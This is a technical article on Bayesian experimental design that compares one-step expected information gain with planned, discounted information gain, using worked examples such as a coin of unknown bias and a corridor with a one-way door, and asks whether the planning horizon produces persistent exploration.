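# One-step versus planned information gain in exploration, and whether the planning horizon produces persistence

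## What information gain is and how the one-step rule uses it

Exploration means choosing actions in order to learn from their outcomes. A laboratory explores when it decides which compound to test next, and a robot explores when it moves its joints to learn how they respond. Statisticians treat exploration as Bayesian experimental design. Machine-learning researchers treat it as active learning when a program picks which examples people should label, and as part of reinforcement learning (training by reward) when each action also changes the situation in which the next one is taken.

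Expected information gain, a quantity these fields share, is the average reduction in uncertainty that an action's outcome will bring. One-step selection chooses the single next action with the highest expected gain, while planned information gain chooses actions to maximize the total gain over many future steps. Which rule a system uses affects how fast it learns. It may also affect whether the system counts as an agent, because a machine that works toward gains far in the future can look like an agent pursuing a goal. This matters because some designers want AI systems that help with science without being agents.

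### Belief and update

Sun, Gomez and Schmidhuber (2011), in *Planning to Be Surprised*, describe exploration as a cycle. The system performs an action $a$, receives an observation $o$, and revises what it holds about some unknown $\theta$, which might be the bias of a coin or the laws by which an environment moves from state to state. What it holds is its belief, a probability distribution over the possible values of $\theta$. After a history $h$ of earlier actions and observations, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

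$$p(\theta \mid h,a,o) = p(\theta \mid h)\,\frac{p(o \mid h,a,\theta)}{p(o \mid h,a)}$$

The fraction compares the observation's probability under one hypothesis with its average probability over all of them. Hypotheses under which the observation was more probable than average gain weight, and the others lose it. Choosing an action does not change the belief until the outcome is observed.

The designer fixes the predictor $p(o \mid h,a,\theta)$ in advance, which limits what the system can learn. In an example from Sun and colleagues, $\theta$ is a number that affects the predictor only through its sign. However long the system explores, it can learn only whether $\theta$ is positive or negative.

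### From entropy to expected gain

Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is. It is the average of $-\log p$ over the possibilities. It is zero when one possibility is certain and highest when all are equally probable. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits, and a fair coin toss has an entropy of 0.693 nats.

Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, took Shannon's work on communication and built from it a measure of what an experiment provides to someone who starts from a given prior belief. He applied it to experiments whose object is knowledge about the world, as opposed to reaching a decision. The measure is still in use: *Deep Adaptive Bayesian Screening* (2026) scores candidate experiments with it. In the notation of Rainforth, Foster and colleagues (2023), in *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design*, the gain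 from one outcome is the entropy of the belief before it minus the entropy after it. Nobody knows the outcome beforehand, so the system averages over all of them, weighting each by the probability that its present belief assigns:

$$g(a \mid h) = H[\theta \mid h] - \mathbb{E}_{o}\,H[\theta \mid h,a,o] = I(\theta; O \mid h,a)$$

The last expression is the mutual information between the unknown and the outcome $O$, meaning the amount that learning one would tell about the other. Mutual information is symmetric, and the symmetry has a practical use. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, turned the formula around so that every entropy in it concerns the outcome:

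$$g(a \mid h) = H[O \mid h,a] - \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\,H[O \mid a,\theta]$$

The term $H[O \mid h,a]$ is the total uncertainty about what will happen. The term subtracted from it is the uncertainty that would remain, on average, if the system already knew $\theta$, which is irreducible noise. The difference is the uncertainty that comes from not knowing $\theta$. It is large when the hypotheses that remain plausible make confident but conflicting predictions. *Galaxy Zoo* (2019), which used the measure to choose which galaxies people should label, similarly describes the target as confident disagreement between possible models.

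The rearrangement also reduces computation. A system with 100 candidate actions and 10 possible outcomes per action has to compute 1,000 hypothetical beliefs in the original form, but needs only its current belief in the rearranged form.

### A coin of unknown bias

Take a coin about which the system knows nothing, so that every bias from 0 to 1 is equally probable. A pair of counts can represent this belief. It starts at [1,1], one imaginary head and one imaginary tail, and each real flip adds one to the matching count. The general version, for any number of outcomes, is the Dirichlet distribution, and Sun and colleagues use a closed formula for the expected gain of one more observation under it. With counts $n_s$ that add up to $n$, and $p_s = n_s/n$ for the predicted probability of outcome $s$, their formula rearranges to

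$$g = -\sum_s p_s \log p_s \;-\; \Big[\psi(n+1) - \sum_s p_s\,\psi(n_s+1)\Big]$$

The sum on the left is the predictive entropy and the bracket is the expected noise, so this is the same subtraction that Houlsby and colleagues use. Here $\psi$ is the digamma function. For whole-number counts it needs no special software, because $\psi(n+1)$ is $1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1n$ minus a constant, and the constant cancels.

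For the untouched coin, the predictive entropy is 0.693 and the expected noise, the term in brackets, is $(1+\tfrac12) - 1 = 0.5$. The first flip therefore has an expected information gain of 0.193 nats. If it lands heads, the counts become [2,1] and the predicted chance of heads rises to two thirds. The predictive entropy falls to 0.637 while the expected noise happens to stay at 0.5, so a second flip has an expected gain of 0.137 nats.

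| Belief about the coin | Predictive entropy | Expected noise | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts [1,1], never flipped | 0.693 | 0.500 | 0.193 |
| Counts [2,1], one head seen | 0.637 | 0.500 | 0.137 |
| Counts [50,50], 49 heads and 49 tails seen | 0.693 | 0.688 | 0.005 |
| Certainly fair | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |

The coin already flipped 98 times is exactly as hard to predict as the new one, but another flip yields only about a fortieth as much information. A coin known for certain to be fair yields none, because its flips are pure noise. Sun and colleagues prove that with two possible outcomes the gain is always below $1/(2n)$, so the gain from repeating one action falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of repetitions.

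A system that looked only at predictive entropy would rate three of these coins as equal. Houlsby and colleagues trace a known failure in classification to selecting by predictive entropy alone. This method works if the noise is the same everywhere, because the subtracted term is then constant. In classification the noise varies, and the method keeps querying points near the boundary between classes, where the labels are nearly random. Using prediction error as a reward causes the same problem in reinforcement learning. Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, point out that it can keep rewarding a system for revisiting well-understood states whose transitions are random. They prove that rewards based on information gain fall to zero once the system is sufficiently certain of the environment.

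Substitutes for the correct measure do not always share that immunity. *Adapting Behavior via Intrinsic Reward* (Linke, Ady and colleagues, 2019) compared 14 rewards in a testbed where each action sampled one of several targets, some of them unlearnable. Rewards for the amount of learning, such as the size of the change in a learner's weights, produced sensible behavior if each learner reduced its own learning rate where it could make no progress. A learner with a fixed learning rate changes its weights after every noisy sample, so it keeps producing reward even when it has nothing left to learn. Rainforth and colleagues warn of a separate problem, which is that the method is only as good as the match between the model and the process that generates the data.

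Rainforth and colleagues score a single outcome by the drop in entropy, while Sun and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new belief has moved from the old one. If the coin that has shown one head lands heads again, the entropy drops by 0.239 nats and the divergence is 0.072. If it lands tails, the entropy *rises* by 0.068, because the surprise leaves the system less sure of the bias, and the divergence is 0.265. Averaged over heads (probability two thirds) and tails (one third), both scores come to 0.137. The two scores are therefore interchangeable for choosing an action in advance, but not for a system that collects its reward after seeing the outcome, when they may even differ in sign.

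Few problems have a closed formula for information gain. When an action has a handful of possible outcomes, a program can enumerate them. When outcomes are continuous or numerous, it has to simulate $N$ of them and then, for each, draw $M$ more samples to estimate how probable that outcome was overall. Rainforth and colleagues explain that this nested estimate is biased for any finite $M$ and that the computation it requires grows as $N \times M$. Newer methods train a model of the outcome distribution once and reuse it, so the computation grows as $N + M$.

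### The one-step rule

With a way to compute the gain, one-step selection is a short loop:

1. List the available actions.
2. For each action, enumerate or simulate the possible outcomes, with the probability that the current belief gives to each.
3. For each of these outcomes, work out the belief that would follow, without adopting it.
4. Compute the gain from each hypothetical belief and average the gains by probability.
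5. Perform the action with the highest average.
6. Update the belief on the real outcome and go back to the start.

With the rearranged formula, a program can compute the same average without performing the hypothetical updates. *Amortized Active Causal Induction with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the same loop for causal discovery, where the actions are interventions on a system whose causal structure is unknown. At each step, the program uses the current posterior as the new prior, estimates the information gain of every candidate intervention, and chooses the one with the largest estimate.

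Suppose there are three coins: one never flipped, one flipped once and landing heads, and one known to be fair. The information gains from flipping them are 0.193, 0.137 and 0, so the rule selects the unflipped coin. Whichever way it lands, the gain from flipping it again is 0.137, the same as for the coin that had already been flipped once. The rule then alternates between these two coins, flipping them almost equally often, and never flips the fair coin.

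The one-step rule responds to its own results but does not plan, because each pass through the loop considers only the next outcome. *PASOA* (2024), a paper on sequential design, describes every experiment under this approach as chosen "as if it was the last one". Suppose there is also a key on the table that opens a box of a hundred new coins. Picking up the key reveals nothing about any coin's bias, so its one-step gain is zero. A flip of either uncertain coin always has some positive gain, so the rule will flip those two coins forever and never pick up the key. The general defect, as Rainforth and colleagues state it, is that the rule takes no account of how a choice now affects the information available from later steps.

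A system can look ahead without being able to respond to results, and vice versa. Batch design, for example, looks ahead but fixes a whole series of experiments before running any of them. *Bayesian Sequential Optimal Experimental Design for Nonlinear Models* (2021) treats batch design and one-step design as restricted versions of the same full problem, both generally suboptimal. *Optimal experimental design* (2024) reports a simulation by Shen and Huan in which a mobile sensor takes four measurements of a drifting contaminant plume to infer the source's position, strength and radius, with a penalty for moving. Over 10,000 simulated runs, batch design scored 2.856 on average, one-step selection 3.057, and a policy that both planned and responded 3.435. The one-step sensor moved toward the latest estimate of the source's position, while the batch sensor used the plume's known drift but could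 not adjust its path in response to measurements.

In that example, responding to results helped more than planning ahead, and doing both helped most. One-step selection remains the default in much of the field for two reasons. Houlsby and colleagues note that the full problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in reasonable time, and that the one-step rule is provably close to optimal in some settings.

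### Three meanings of "horizon"

Writers on exploration use the word "horizon" for at least three different things.

The objective horizon is how far into the future gains count toward the quantity the system maximizes. Either a fixed end point or a discount factor can set it. A discount factor is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a gain's value once for each step of delay. At a discount factor of 0.9, a gain ten steps away counts for about 35 percent as much as an immediate one.

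Lookahead depth is how many steps the system simulates before it chooses. *Replication or exploration?* (2017) uses "horizon" for the number of further design steps the search examines, so the one-step rule has a horizon of zero.

The last meaning is how long the system keeps a plan before making a new one. It can plan fifty steps, carry out one, and then replan, or it can carry out all fifty without using new observations.

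Confusing objective horizon with lookahead depth causes the most trouble. The two can differ when a method uses a value function, which estimates the total future gain available from a given state. *Optimal experimental design* describes a method that simulates one experiment ahead and then adds such an estimate for everything after it, so its depth is one but its objective covers all remaining experiments. The standard name for this method is "one-step lookahead", and the text warns against mistaking it for the greedy rule.

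A one-step *measure* of information gain can also mislead, because the method that uses it may still optimize for gain over many steps. *VIME* (Houthooft, Chen and colleagues, 2016) computes the gain from each transition separately and adds it to the reward at that step. Caron and colleagues describe this as a one-step gain without a multi-step planner, and they are right that the method has no explicit lookahead. But the reinforcement-learning algorithm that receives these rewards maximizes their discounted sum over a whole trajectory, so it can learn to pass through uninformative states to reach informative ones, which the one-step rule cannot do.

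| Method | Objective horizon | Lookahead depth | How long a plan lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step selection, repeated | One outcome | One step | One action |
| Batch design | Whole series | Whole series | Whole series |
| One-step lookahead with a value function | All remaining experiments | One step | One action |
| Information gain as a reinforcement-learning reward | Whole trajectory, discounted | None | No explicit plan |
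| Discounted planning with a fresh plan each step | Unlimited, discounted | Unlimited, within the current model | One action |

The bottom row describes the practical algorithm of Sun and colleagues, which computes a complete policy from the current belief, takes one action, updates the belief, and recomputes the policy. Three of the five methods follow each plan for only one action, yet their objective horizons range from a single outcome to unlimited. Frequent replanning is therefore very weak evidence about whether a system's objective includes distant outcomes.

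### Persistence

An earlier plume experiment shows how behavior changes when the objective covers more than one measurement. In *Sequential Bayesian optimal experimental design via approximate dynamic programming* (2016), a vehicle takes two measurements, and the wind carries the plume to the right between them. The one-step rule chose the best first measurement after accounting for the penalty for moving, and the vehicle then had to chase the plume. The planned policy usually sent the vehicle right from the start, so that it would be in place when the plume arrived. The planned policy scored 0.15 and the one-step rule 0.07, each with a standard error of 0.02.

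Moving early for the sake of a later measurement takes only two steps, too few to show much about how a system tends to behave. Persistence is a stronger property. It means continuing toward a distant outcome through steps with no immediate gain, and resuming or rerouting after an interruption. A one-step selector that flips the same coin fifty times in a row is not persistent, because every flip yields information immediately. A batch design that keeps executing its list after somebody has moved the equipment is not persistent either, because it cannot find another way to the result.

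One-step selection and planning both maximize information gain, but only planning counts gains after the next step. Comparing them can therefore test whether persistence comes from pursuing information or from valuing later gains. If pursuing information causes it, repeated one-step selection should also produce persistence, and shortening the objective horizon should not remove it. If valuing later gains causes it, persistence should appear under a long objective horizon whatever the system is collecting, and should disappear when the horizon is cut to one step.

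## How to plan for the total information still to come

Sun and colleagues show that the total information a planner expects to gain splits into one-step gains, each computed from the belief the planner will have at that point. The planner can therefore find the best course of action by working backward from the last step.

### Why expected gains add up

Call the belief before the first action $b_0$, the belief after the first observation $b_1$, and the belief after the second $b_2$. Write $D$ for the distance between two beliefs, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The gain over both steps is

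$$D(b_2\,\|\,b_0)=\int b_2\log\frac{b_2}{b_1}\,d\theta+\int b_2\log\frac{b_1}{b_0}\,d\theta$$

The first integral is the gain from the second step alone. The second integral looks like the gain from the first step, except that it weights the logarithm by $b_2$ where $D(b_1\,\|\,b_0)$ would weight it by $b_1$. This difference disappears on average. Before the second observation arrives, the beliefs that might follow it, weighted by their predicted probabilities, average out to the current belief:

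$$\sum_o p(o)\,p(\theta\mid o)=p(\theta)\sum_o p(o\mid\theta)=p(\theta)$$

A system that could predict which way its belief would move on average ought to have moved it already. Averaging the first equation over the second observation therefore gives

$$\mathbb{E}\,D(b_2\,\|\,b_0)=D(b_1\,\|\,b_0)+\mathbb{E}\,D(b_2\,\|\,b_1)$$

Repeating the argument extends the equality to any number of steps. Cheng and Huan (2025) prove in *Optimal Stopping for Sequential Bayesian Experimental Design* that it also holds if the system decides when to stop experimenting.

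The equality holds for expected gains but not for realized ones. For example, if the first flip of the coin of unknown bias lands heads, the realized gain is 0.193 nats. The table compares the sum of the realized gains from the two flips with the distance between the final belief and the initial one.

| Second flip | Probability | Sum of the two gains | Distance from the initial belief |
|---|---|---|---|
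| Heads | 2/3 | 0.265 | 0.432 |
| Tails | 1/3 | 0.458 | 0.125 |
| Average | | 0.330 | 0.330 |

After the second flip lands tails, the belief is closer to the prior (0.125) than it was after one flip (0.193), even though both flips had positive gains. Sun and colleagues plot the same effect over 1,000 samples from a distribution with three outcomes. The sum of one-step gains rises steadily while the distance from the prior fluctuates, and the gap between them becomes large. They conclude that these gains work as additive rewards only for a system that plans ahead. *Bayesian Effective Dimension from Information Growth* (2025) describes mutual information as a property of the whole experiment, not of one realized belief.

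The drops in entropy at each step would add up to the total drop whatever the outcomes, because the intermediate entropies cancel. But entropy can rise in a single step, as it did when the coin landed tails after heads.

Additivity also lets the one-step rule and the planner share one objective. *Sequential Bayesian optimal experimental design via approximate dynamic programming* points out that a greedy designer ignores any reward that comes only at the end of a series of experiments. If the whole information gain were counted as a final reward, the one-step rule would have nothing to maximize until the last experiment. Splitting the total into stages gives the rule an information gain to maximize at every step.

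### The recursion

Let $q^\tau(h,a)$ be the value of taking action $a$ after history $h$ when $\tau$ actions remain, this one included. With one action left, the value is the expected information gain $g(a\mid h)$. With more than one,

$$q^{\tau}(h,a)=g(a\mid h)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{o}\Big[\max_{a'}\,q^{\tau-1}(hao,a')\Big]$$

where $hao$ is the history extended by the action and its observation, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. In words, the value of an action is its immediate gain plus the discounted value, on average, of the best action afterwards. Setting $\gamma$ to zero or $\tau$ to one gives back the one-step rule.

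The maximum over next actions is taken inside the average over observations, because the system chooses its next action after seeing the observation. The solution is therefore a policy, which can specify a different action for each outcome. The proof that this policy is optimal uses induction on the number of actions left. With one action left, taking the largest immediate gain is optimal. If the policy is optimal for the last $\tau$ actions, then choosing the action with the largest sum of immediate gain and later value is optimal for $\tau+1$.

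*A Dynamic Programming Algorithm for Finding an Optimal Sequence of Informative Measurements* (Loxley and Cheung, 2021) works through a small example in which a ship searches for a submarine hidden in one of nine squares on a 3-by-3 grid. The ship's sonar covers its own square and the squares directly above, below and beside it. Between searches, the ship can move one square diagonally or two squares in a straight line. The greedy ship starts in the center, where it covers five squares and expects to gain 2.28 bits. Only the corners remain, and each further search covers one of them, so the ship may need four searches. Starting at the middle of an edge covers four squares and yields an expected 1.88 bits, but the next two searches cover three more squares and then one. If those eight squares are empty, the submarine must be in the ninth, so three searches always suffice. The planned path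 gains 0.4 bits less on the first search but reduces the maximum number of searches by one.

### Why an unlimited horizon needs a discount

With a fixed number of steps, the recursion works at $\gamma=1$, where a late gain counts as much as an early one. Without a fixed end, the total gain may be infinite. For the coin of unknown bias, the expected total gain is 0.85 nats after ten flips, 1.90 after a hundred and about 3.04 after a thousand. The expected gain from each flip is smaller than from the one before, but the total grows without limit. Sun and colleagues give its growth as $\log T$ for $T$ flips, up to a constant factor. The factor is one half, because *Predictive Information* shows that $N$ observations provide about $(K/2)\ln N$ nats about a model with $K$ unknown parameters, and the coin has one.

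Planning is meaningless when the total is infinite, because it can't rank the policies. Flipping the coin forever scores infinity, and so does exploring a richer environment first and then flipping the coin forever. A discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 makes the totals finite in ordinary cases. Sun and colleagues interpret $\gamma$ as the system's chance of surviving each step. With probability $1-\gamma$ it has to leave the environment, so a gain ten steps away counts only if the system is still there. At $\gamma=0.9$, the system lasts ten steps on average.

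Sun and colleagues also bound what a planner loses by ignoring everything after step $\tau$, for an environment with finitely many states and actions and a planner that represents its beliefs as counts. The loss is at most $g_{\max}\gamma^{\tau}/(1-\gamma)$, where $g_{\max}$ is the largest one-step gain currently available anywhere in the environment. If $g_{\max}$ is 0.193 nats, the gain from a coin that has not yet been flipped, and $\gamma=0.9$, ignoring everything after step 50 loses less than 0.01 nats.

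Discounting does not make the total information gain finite in every environment. Sun and colleagues construct an environment with an endless row of gambling machines, in which later machines have more possible outcomes and more to learn about. The number of machines within reach grows so fast that the largest available gain increases faster than any discount reduces it, and the total is infinite again. For the discounted total to be finite, the amount there is to learn, or the speed at which it grows, must have a limit.

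### The cost of an exact solution

The recursion is easy to program and expensive to run. Each step of lookahead branches over every action and every observation, so a search of depth $\tau$ costs on the order of

$$(\text{observations}\times\text{actions})^{\tau}$$

A planning tree with two actions and two possible observations per step has about a million branches after ten steps and about a trillion after twenty. With 60 possible observations instead of two, it has about three trillion after six steps.

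Dynamic programming usually reduces computation by storing the value of each state and reusing it, but this helps less here because the belief is part of the state. *Learning controllable dynamics through informative exploration* (Loxley and Sommer, 2025) gives the recursion for a system that counts transitions between states. Its value function depends on the current position and the entire table of counts, and the number of possible tables grows exponentially with time.

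Arbelaiz, Arora and Pillow (2026), in *Information-theoretic receding-horizon active learning of nonlinear dynamical systems*, reach the same recursion for continuous systems, call it impractical to solve, and simplify it. Their planner searches for a fixed sequence of inputs. It simulates how each candidate sequence would change both the physical system and the belief, applies only the first input of the best sequence, and plans again after the next observation. The planner accounts for diminishing returns because the simulated belief becomes more precise over the sequence. It does not account for the possibility of adapting later inputs to new observations.

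One study tested horizons of 2, 5, 10 and 15 steps on a simulated system with two stable resting points separated by a barrier, using 20 runs of 250 samples each. Longer horizons generally reduced uncertainty faster, left fewer runs with high uncertainty at the end, and more readily drove the system across the barrier. The shortest horizon was two steps, so the experiment did not test the one-step rule. The strongest competing method had no information objective and drove the system with slowly varying random noise, whose pushes lasted long enough to carry it over the barrier. Sustained movement through a hard region is therefore weak evidence of planning, because slowly varying noise can also produce it.

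Planning can be suboptimal if it ignores how later actions could respond to new observations. *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making* (2026) reports a result by Da Costa and colleagues about expected free energy, a score that combines reward with information. Ranking fixed sequences of actions by this score is guaranteed to give optimal behavior only at a horizon of one step. A recursive version, which considers the beliefs that might follow each outcome, is optimal at any finite horizon.

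### A corridor with a one-way door

A small example can be solved exactly. A system stands at a bench with a probe that reads a hidden bit. The bit is equally likely to be zero or one, and each reading is correct 60 percent of the time. A door beside the bench leads to a corridor and locks behind anyone who passes through it. Reaching the far end of the corridor takes $L$ steps, including the step through the door, and none of them reveals anything. One further action opens a cabinet, which shows a second, unrelated bit exactly. After that there is nothing more to learn.

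The first probe has an expected gain of 0.029 bits, and every later probe also has a positive expected gain. Passing through the door has an expected gain of zero, so the one-step rule never leaves the bench. It never picked up the key to the box of coins for the same reason. With $L=5$ and six actions in total, six probes gain 0.16 bits on average. A planner that leaves at once gains nothing from its first five actions and 1 bit from the sixth.

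Now remove the limit of six actions and set the discount factor to 0.9. Leaving at once is worth $0.9^L$ bits. Suppose, generously, that the probe never lost any of its yield. Probing forever would then be worth $0.029/(1-0.9)$, or 0.29 bits, and probing $m$ times before leaving would be worth

$$(1-0.9^m)\times 0.29+0.9^m\times 0.9^L$$

This is a weighted average of 0.29 and $0.9^L$. If $0.9^L$ is the larger of the two, probing first never improves on leaving at once. At $L=11$ it is 0.314, so the planner leaves immediately. At $L=12$ it is 0.282, and even one probe before leaving is slightly better.

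In longer corridors, the planner probes until the probe's yield has fallen, then leaves. Deciding how far the yield must fall is a stopping problem. Cheng and Huan prove that, for a given way of choosing experiments, it is best to stop exactly when the value of stopping is at least the expected value of continuing. They contrast this rule with the common practice of stopping when some statistic crosses a fixed threshold. In one of their examples, the same threshold ends one run after its first experiment, before larger rewards arrive, and lets another run continue past its best point because the statistic never crosses the threshold.

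In the corridor with $L=20$, a planner that looked only at the next probe would leave once the yield fell below $0.1\times0.9^{20}$, about 0.012 bits, which happens when one answer leads the other by five readings. The exact solution is to stay until the lead reaches seven, because another reading might go against the leading answer, which would make the system less certain and raise the yield of later probes.

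| Discount factor | Steps to the cabinet | When the planner leaves the bench |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Up to 11 | At once |
| 0.9 | 20 | At a lead of seven readings, after 31 probes on average |
| 0.5 | 5 | At a lead of five readings, after 19 probes on average |
| 0 (the one-step rule) | Any | Never |

In the third row, a low discount factor reduces the value of the cabinet, so the planner stays at the bench until the probe is worth even less. The planner still leaves eventually, because the probe's yield falls toward zero while the cabinet keeps some value at any discount factor above zero.

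Limited lookahead has a different effect. When $L=5$, the planner needs six actions to reach the cabinet. If it simulates only five and has no value function, it finds nothing in the corridor and stays at the bench forever, even with a discount factor of 0.99. With a discount factor of 0.9, it leaves the bench if it simulates $L+1$ actions, or if it simulates only one action but has a value function that assigns the correct value to the corridor's entrance.

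Removing the discount creates another problem, because a planner that always looks a fixed number of actions ahead may never leave. A planner that has exactly twenty actions and counts them all equally will probe fourteen times and leave with just enough time to reach the cabinet, which is the best policy for twenty actions. But if the planner always looks seven actions ahead and replans after each one, probing once and then leaving always looks better than leaving now, so it probes again each time. Arbelaiz and colleagues shorten their planning window as the end of the experiment approaches, which would make the planner in the corridor leave in time.

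Leaving early also loses information. With $L=5$ and $\gamma=0.9$, the planner never learns anything about the bit at the bench because the door has locked, though over a long life it could have learned nearly all of both bits. A discount factor expresses how much delay matters, so a designer who adopts one only to keep the sums finite may get a system that skips things it could have learned.

### Planning with a frozen belief

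The corridor is solvable because the belief at the bench reduces to one number, the lead of one answer over the other. For larger problems, Sun and colleagues propose planning as though the belief will not change. In frozen-belief planning, the program works out the gain of every action in every state from the current counts and treats these gains as fixed rewards. It also treats the currently predicted transition probabilities as the true ones. The recursion becomes

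$$\tilde q(s,a)=g(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,\max_{a'}\tilde q(s',a')$$

where $s$ is the current state and $s'$ the next. This is an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem with known rewards, and dynamic programming solves it in time polynomial in the number of states and actions. The system solves the problem again after every action, with updated counts. *Generalized Information Gathering Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (2026) separates how a belief actually changes during execution from how a planner predicts it will change. In those terms, the actual belief here changes after every action while the predicted belief stands still.

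Sun and colleagues prove that the error is at most $K/c^2$, where $c$ is the smallest count for any pair of state and action, including the prior's counts, and $K$ depends only on the number of states and the discount factor. The values shrink more slowly, roughly as $1/c$, so the ratio of the exact value to the approximate one tends to 1 as $c$ grows.

That last result requires an environment in which the system can always get from any state to any other. The corridor with the one-way door doesn't meet this condition, so counts at the bench stop growing once the door has locked. The bound is also of little use early in exploration, when most of the information is still to be gained, because a single untried action anywhere keeps $c$ at its initial value. The paper concludes that the "optimality" of the approximation has been established, but this is true only in the long run.

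The method's main fault is that it overestimates the total information gain. A planner with a frozen belief values ten flips of the untouched coin at 1.93 nats, ten times the gain from the first flip. The true expected gain is 0.85 nats, and the tenth flip contributes only 0.04 of that.

An overcount can change decisions. Suppose the system can keep looking into the open cabinet once it reaches the end of the corridor. It learns nothing from a second look, but with a frozen belief the planner counts one bit for every look. At a discount factor of 0.9, it values the cabinet at ten bits, so it leaves the bench at once for any corridor of up to 33 steps. The correct limit is 11.

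Freezing the belief can also make the planner underestimate the information still to come. Suppose instead that opening the cabinet ends the run, so that its bit counts once, and take $L=20$. At the start, the frozen planner estimates 0.29 bits, while the true value is 0.23. By the time one answer leads by five readings, it estimates 0.122 bits, while the true value is 0.135. It ignores the chance that a contrary reading will make the probe more useful again, so it leaves at a lead of five, while the exact planner waits for a lead of seven. On average, the frozen planner takes 19 probes and the exact planner takes 31. Replanning after every action keeps the planner's current belief correct, but each new plan still treats that belief as fixed.

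### What happened in the 2011 experiment

Sun and colleagues tried the method on an environment of 60 states. Five densely connected states stood at each end, with random transitions among them, and a corridor of 50 states joined the two groups. The system had two actions, which moved it along the corridor with certainty. It began with a belief that gave all 60 states equal probability as the result of any action, and its task was to learn all the transition probabilities. The comparison had four methods:

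- random choice between the two actions
- one-step selection
- frozen-belief planning
- Q-learning, a reinforcement-learning method that learns action values from experience, with the realized information gain as its reward

The paper shows one run of 4,000 steps, described as typical, and reports the results as plots, without numerical values or repeated runs. Frozen-belief planning accumulated clearly more information than the other methods, especially early on. Random choice had difficulty crossing the corridor, and Q-learning stayed in the group of states where it started. However, one-step selection traveled back and forth between the two groups, as the planner did.

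The one-step rule could cross this corridor because the system did not yet know where the actions led from any of the 50 states. Under the paper's prior, the first try of an action in a new state has an expected gain of about 3.1 nats, many times that of a first coin flip, so each new stretch of corridor offered an immediate gain. The experiment shows that planning can collect information faster, but not that a long journey requires it. An observer who saw only the system's position over time could easily have mistaken the one-step rule for a planner.

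Q-learning failed even though it is built to maximize future reward. Sun and colleagues explain that moves into the corridor are so predictable that their information gain falls to virtually zero after a few attempts. The learned value of entering then drops below the value of staying among the random transitions. The far group of states could have raised that value, but Q-learning learns from rewards it has received and never reached those states. Its value estimates therefore left out the gain available there, so its objective of maximizing future reward was of little use.

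Loxley and Sommer used a smaller environment in which the one-step rule does fail. It has two states and two actions. One action moves the system from the first state to the second, from which it can never return, and the other leaves it where it is. The one-step rule moved to the second state immediately and lost all access to the first. The planner estimated later gains by simulating the one-step rule up to the end of the 20 steps. It stayed in the first state for six steps, sampling the action that kept it there, before moving to the second. Even random choice learned more than the one-step rule, because on average it stayed in the first state slightly longer.

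The authors then added 98 more states and used each learned model to choose actions in a task with costs. The planner's model led to a total cost of 2, the lowest possible, while the models from the greedy rule and from random choice each led to a cost of 100. The planner's lookahead drew simulated outcomes from the true environment, which gave it an advantage that a robot or a laboratory exploring an unknown world would lack, since either would have to draw them from its own imperfect model.

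## How to tell whether one-step selection is enough

The corridor with the one-way door was designed to make the one-step rule fail. In many other problems, the rule does nearly as well as a planner with far less computation. Four questions can help a designer tell which kind of problem they have.

1. *Can the system ask every query at any time?* If it can, leaving a query for later costs nothing except the delay. If it cannot, the order matters. Suppose query A yields 1 bit and is available today and tomorrow, while query B yields 0.9 bits and is available only today. One-step selection takes A today and has nothing left to ask tomorrow. Taking B first yields 1.9 bits over the two days.
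2. *Do repeated queries yield less each time?* If they do, the gain from the first use is a ceiling on every later use, so a query that looks poor now will stay poor. But suppose a laboratory wants to know whether a sample changes overnight. The first measurement yields nothing about the change and the second yields the whole answer, so the one-step rule has no reason to start.
3. *Do the answers combine additively?* If they do, the system can judge each query alone. But a fuel gauge may be wired backwards, with a probability of one half. Reading it then reveals nothing about whether the tank is full, and neither does inspecting the wiring, but the two answers together settle the matter.
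4. *Does any action change what the system can ask later?* The value of such an action lies in the gains from other queries, and its own one-step gain leaves that value out. The key to the box of coins adds queries, and the one-way door removes them.

One-step selection is exactly optimal if all queries use the same amount of resources, the same queries are always available whatever the agent does, repeating a query yields less information each time, and the answer to one query doesn't affect how much information another yields. The largest remaining gain is then always available immediately, and postponing it has no benefit.

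Additivity in this sense is stricter than the additivity of successive gains that Sun and colleagues proved. It requires two answers together to give exactly the sum of the information each would give alone. Most answers overlap, so a pair gives less than the sum, but this does limited harm to one-step selection. The greater harm comes from pairs that give more than the sum, like the gauge and its wiring.

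### What diminishing returns guarantee

A measure of value is submodular if a query never adds more value to a large set of queries than to a smaller set contained in it. Suppose a designer has to choose $k$ queries in advance from a list and does so greedily, each time adding the query that most increases the set's value. If the value is submodular and extra queries never reduce it, the greedy set has at least $1-1/e$, or about 63 percent, of the value of the best set of $k$ queries.

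The proof is short. Let $F(S)$ be the value of the queries chosen so far and $F^*$ the value of the best set. Adding all $k$ members of the best set to $S$ would bring the total to at least $F^*$. By submodularity, the amounts that these members would add to $S$ individually sum to at least $F^*-F(S)$, so one of them must add at least a $k$-th of that. The greedy choice adds no less. Each choice therefore closes at least $1/k$ of the remaining gap, and after $k$ choices the gap is at most

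$$\left(1-\frac1k\right)^k F^* \le \frac{F^*}{e}$$

For two queries the guarantee is 75 percent, and for ten it is 65 percent.

Expected information gain is submodular if the noise in different outcomes is independent once $\theta$ is known. The gain from an outcome $O_2$ is $H[O_2]-H[O_2\mid\theta]$ at the start and $H[O_2\mid O_1]-H[O_2\mid\theta]$ after observing $O_1$. The noise term $H[O_2\mid\theta]$ is the same in both, and learning $O_1$ cannot raise the average uncertainty about $O_2$, so it cannot raise the average gain from $O_2$.

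This argument holds only if $\theta$ contains everything the outcomes depend on. The fuel gauge example fails this condition when $\theta$ covers only the tank, because the reading also depends on the wiring. If $\theta$ covers both, reading the gauge yields 1 bit and so does inspecting the wiring, and one-step selection works perfectly. A system that explores to answer one narrow question is therefore more vulnerable to this failure than one that explores to learn its whole environment.

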